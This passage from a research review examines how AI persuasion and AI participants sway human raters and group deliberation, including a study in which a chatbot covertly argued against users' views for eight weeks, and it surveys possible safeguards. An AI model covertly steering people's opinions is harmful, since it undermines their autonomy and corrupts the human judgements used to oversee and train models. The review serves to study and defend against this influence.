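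Whether an AI system is trying to persuade matters more in politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model shifted people's views when researchers told it to argue for one side, but had no detectable effect in ordinary informational conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' opinions by 21 points.

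Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of chatbots, since chatbots can't force users to sit through an argument. But an employer can require raters to do so. A deliberative rating protocol that includes an argument with an AI system is much more like the conversation that moved opinions by 21 points than the occasional remark that moved them by 1.

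The AI's influence on raters may also carry over into their later work. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation remained a month later, and conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. A developer who wants to limit the AI's influence may therefore prefer a short written argument to a chat, although a rater can't question a written argument.

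### Drafting a group's common view

AI can also help people deliberate without taking a side. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write statements that members of a group could all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in four steps:

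1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, usually a political one.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. Members read the winning statement and write criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised version.

The trials involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Opinions within groups also moved closer together. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. The researchers obtained similar results with a sample chosen to represent the British population.

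None of these measures shows that anyone corrected an error. The second model, like a reward model, predicts what people will endorse, and people can endorse a false claim. If everyone in a group thinks six grams is safe, a statement that repeats this belief will probably do well in the simulated election. The system doesn't check facts, so someone would have to. It seems better suited to drafting a rating guideline that people with different values can accept, such as one on when a chatbot should offer sympathy before advice.

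### AI agents in the group

An AI system that joins a discussion as a member can influence the result without arguing for anything. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants described an abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, software paired participants at random and showed them their partner's description and how similar it was to their own. The researchers varied the proportion of participants who were AI agents.

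When one participant in eight was an AI agent, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups. When a third were AI agents, the descriptions were 23% less alike. When three-quarters were AI agents, agreement was strong again, but people had mostly adopted the AI agents' way of describing the shape. Groups with few AI agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups dominated by AI agents used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

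The AI agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI partner, but gradually adopted it as it became common. Neither description of the shape is wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy. Still, five copies of a model in a rating discussion could look like five independent opinions when they are closer to one.

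### Simulated discussion

Developers could save still more by leaving people out of the discussion. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated discussions with real ones. Two education experts had independently labelled 825 remarks by tutors by teaching strategy. They disagreed on 336 and then discussed their labels to reach a consensus. The researchers gave each expert's original label to a copy of GPT-4o and had the two copies exchange arguments for up to ten rounds.

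The simulated discussions reached the experts' consensus in 52.1% of cases, or 47.6% when each copy also received a description based on the relevant expert's doctoral thesis. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would have matched the consensus half the time. Without the thesis descriptions, 38 discussions ended without agreement, and about 59% of the rest matched the experts' consensus. Even so, the simulation recovered little of whatever led the experts to their consensus.

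Simulated groups also agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human discussions of the card puzzle that groups solve much better than individuals. Each AI agent started with one real participant's answer. Among the 45 discussions in which every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the AI groups, or 96% when the model reasoned at length before replying.

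Shao then replaced the familiar cards with new words but kept the logic the same. The reasoning model's groups still almost always agreed, but 74% of all its groups agreed on a wrong answer. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) describes a similar narrowing in simulated discussions about how to categorise text, in which AI agents used increasingly similar words and fewer concepts.

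He and colleagues had more success using AI to find difficult cases than using it to settle them. Six models labelled 6,595 new remarks, and the experts then labelled and explained some of the remarks the models disagreed on most. An AI model turned their explanations into revised instructions. AI labellers who followed these instructions matched the experts' consensus 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that the experts had developed over six months of weekly meetings. This approach makes good use of expert time, but it would miss any mistake that all six models share.

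### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Telling raters that a suggestion comes from AI appears to do little. When Schroeder and colleagues labelled some suggestions as coming from AI, workers still adopted most of them. In *Just the Facts*, people warned that the AI would try to persuade them changed their beliefs roughly as much as people who got no warning. The AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, however, so resisting it would not have been an improvement. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a brief lesson, which suggests that raters may need some explanation as well as a label.

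In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy. Asking people to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer, probably because it meant more work. People with unfavourable attitudes to AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, but also rejected more correct suggestions. A developer could recruit both, but selecting only sceptics might make the raters less representative on questions of taste.

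Shorter arguments are another option. Limiting length and speed removed the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, but the AI was still persuasive. *Just the Facts* found that AI responses about half the usual length very probably kept at least half of their effect on conspiracy beliefs.

Showing both sides has the strongest support on factual questions. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of sessions with a single adviser. But in Palta and colleagues' study, raters became worse at separating good answers from bad after reading both sides. The arguments they read contained no evidence to check and no replies to the other side, whereas Rahman and colleagues' debaters cited sources, rebutted each other and answered questions. A developer who shows both sides should probably include these features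 and use software to confirm that each quotation is real.

Developers can also use raters' confidence to decide which judgements to keep. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements of human judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but they discarded nearly three-quarters of the judgements. Filtering this way would be expensive, and on questions of taste it would favour people with strong opinions.

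Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both recorded each judge's answer before showing any AI argument, which lets researchers count corrections and new mistakes separately. Neither group tested whether writing down an answer first makes people harder to mislead. A developer could test this by asking only some raters for a first answer, then showing all of them an argument known to be wrong.
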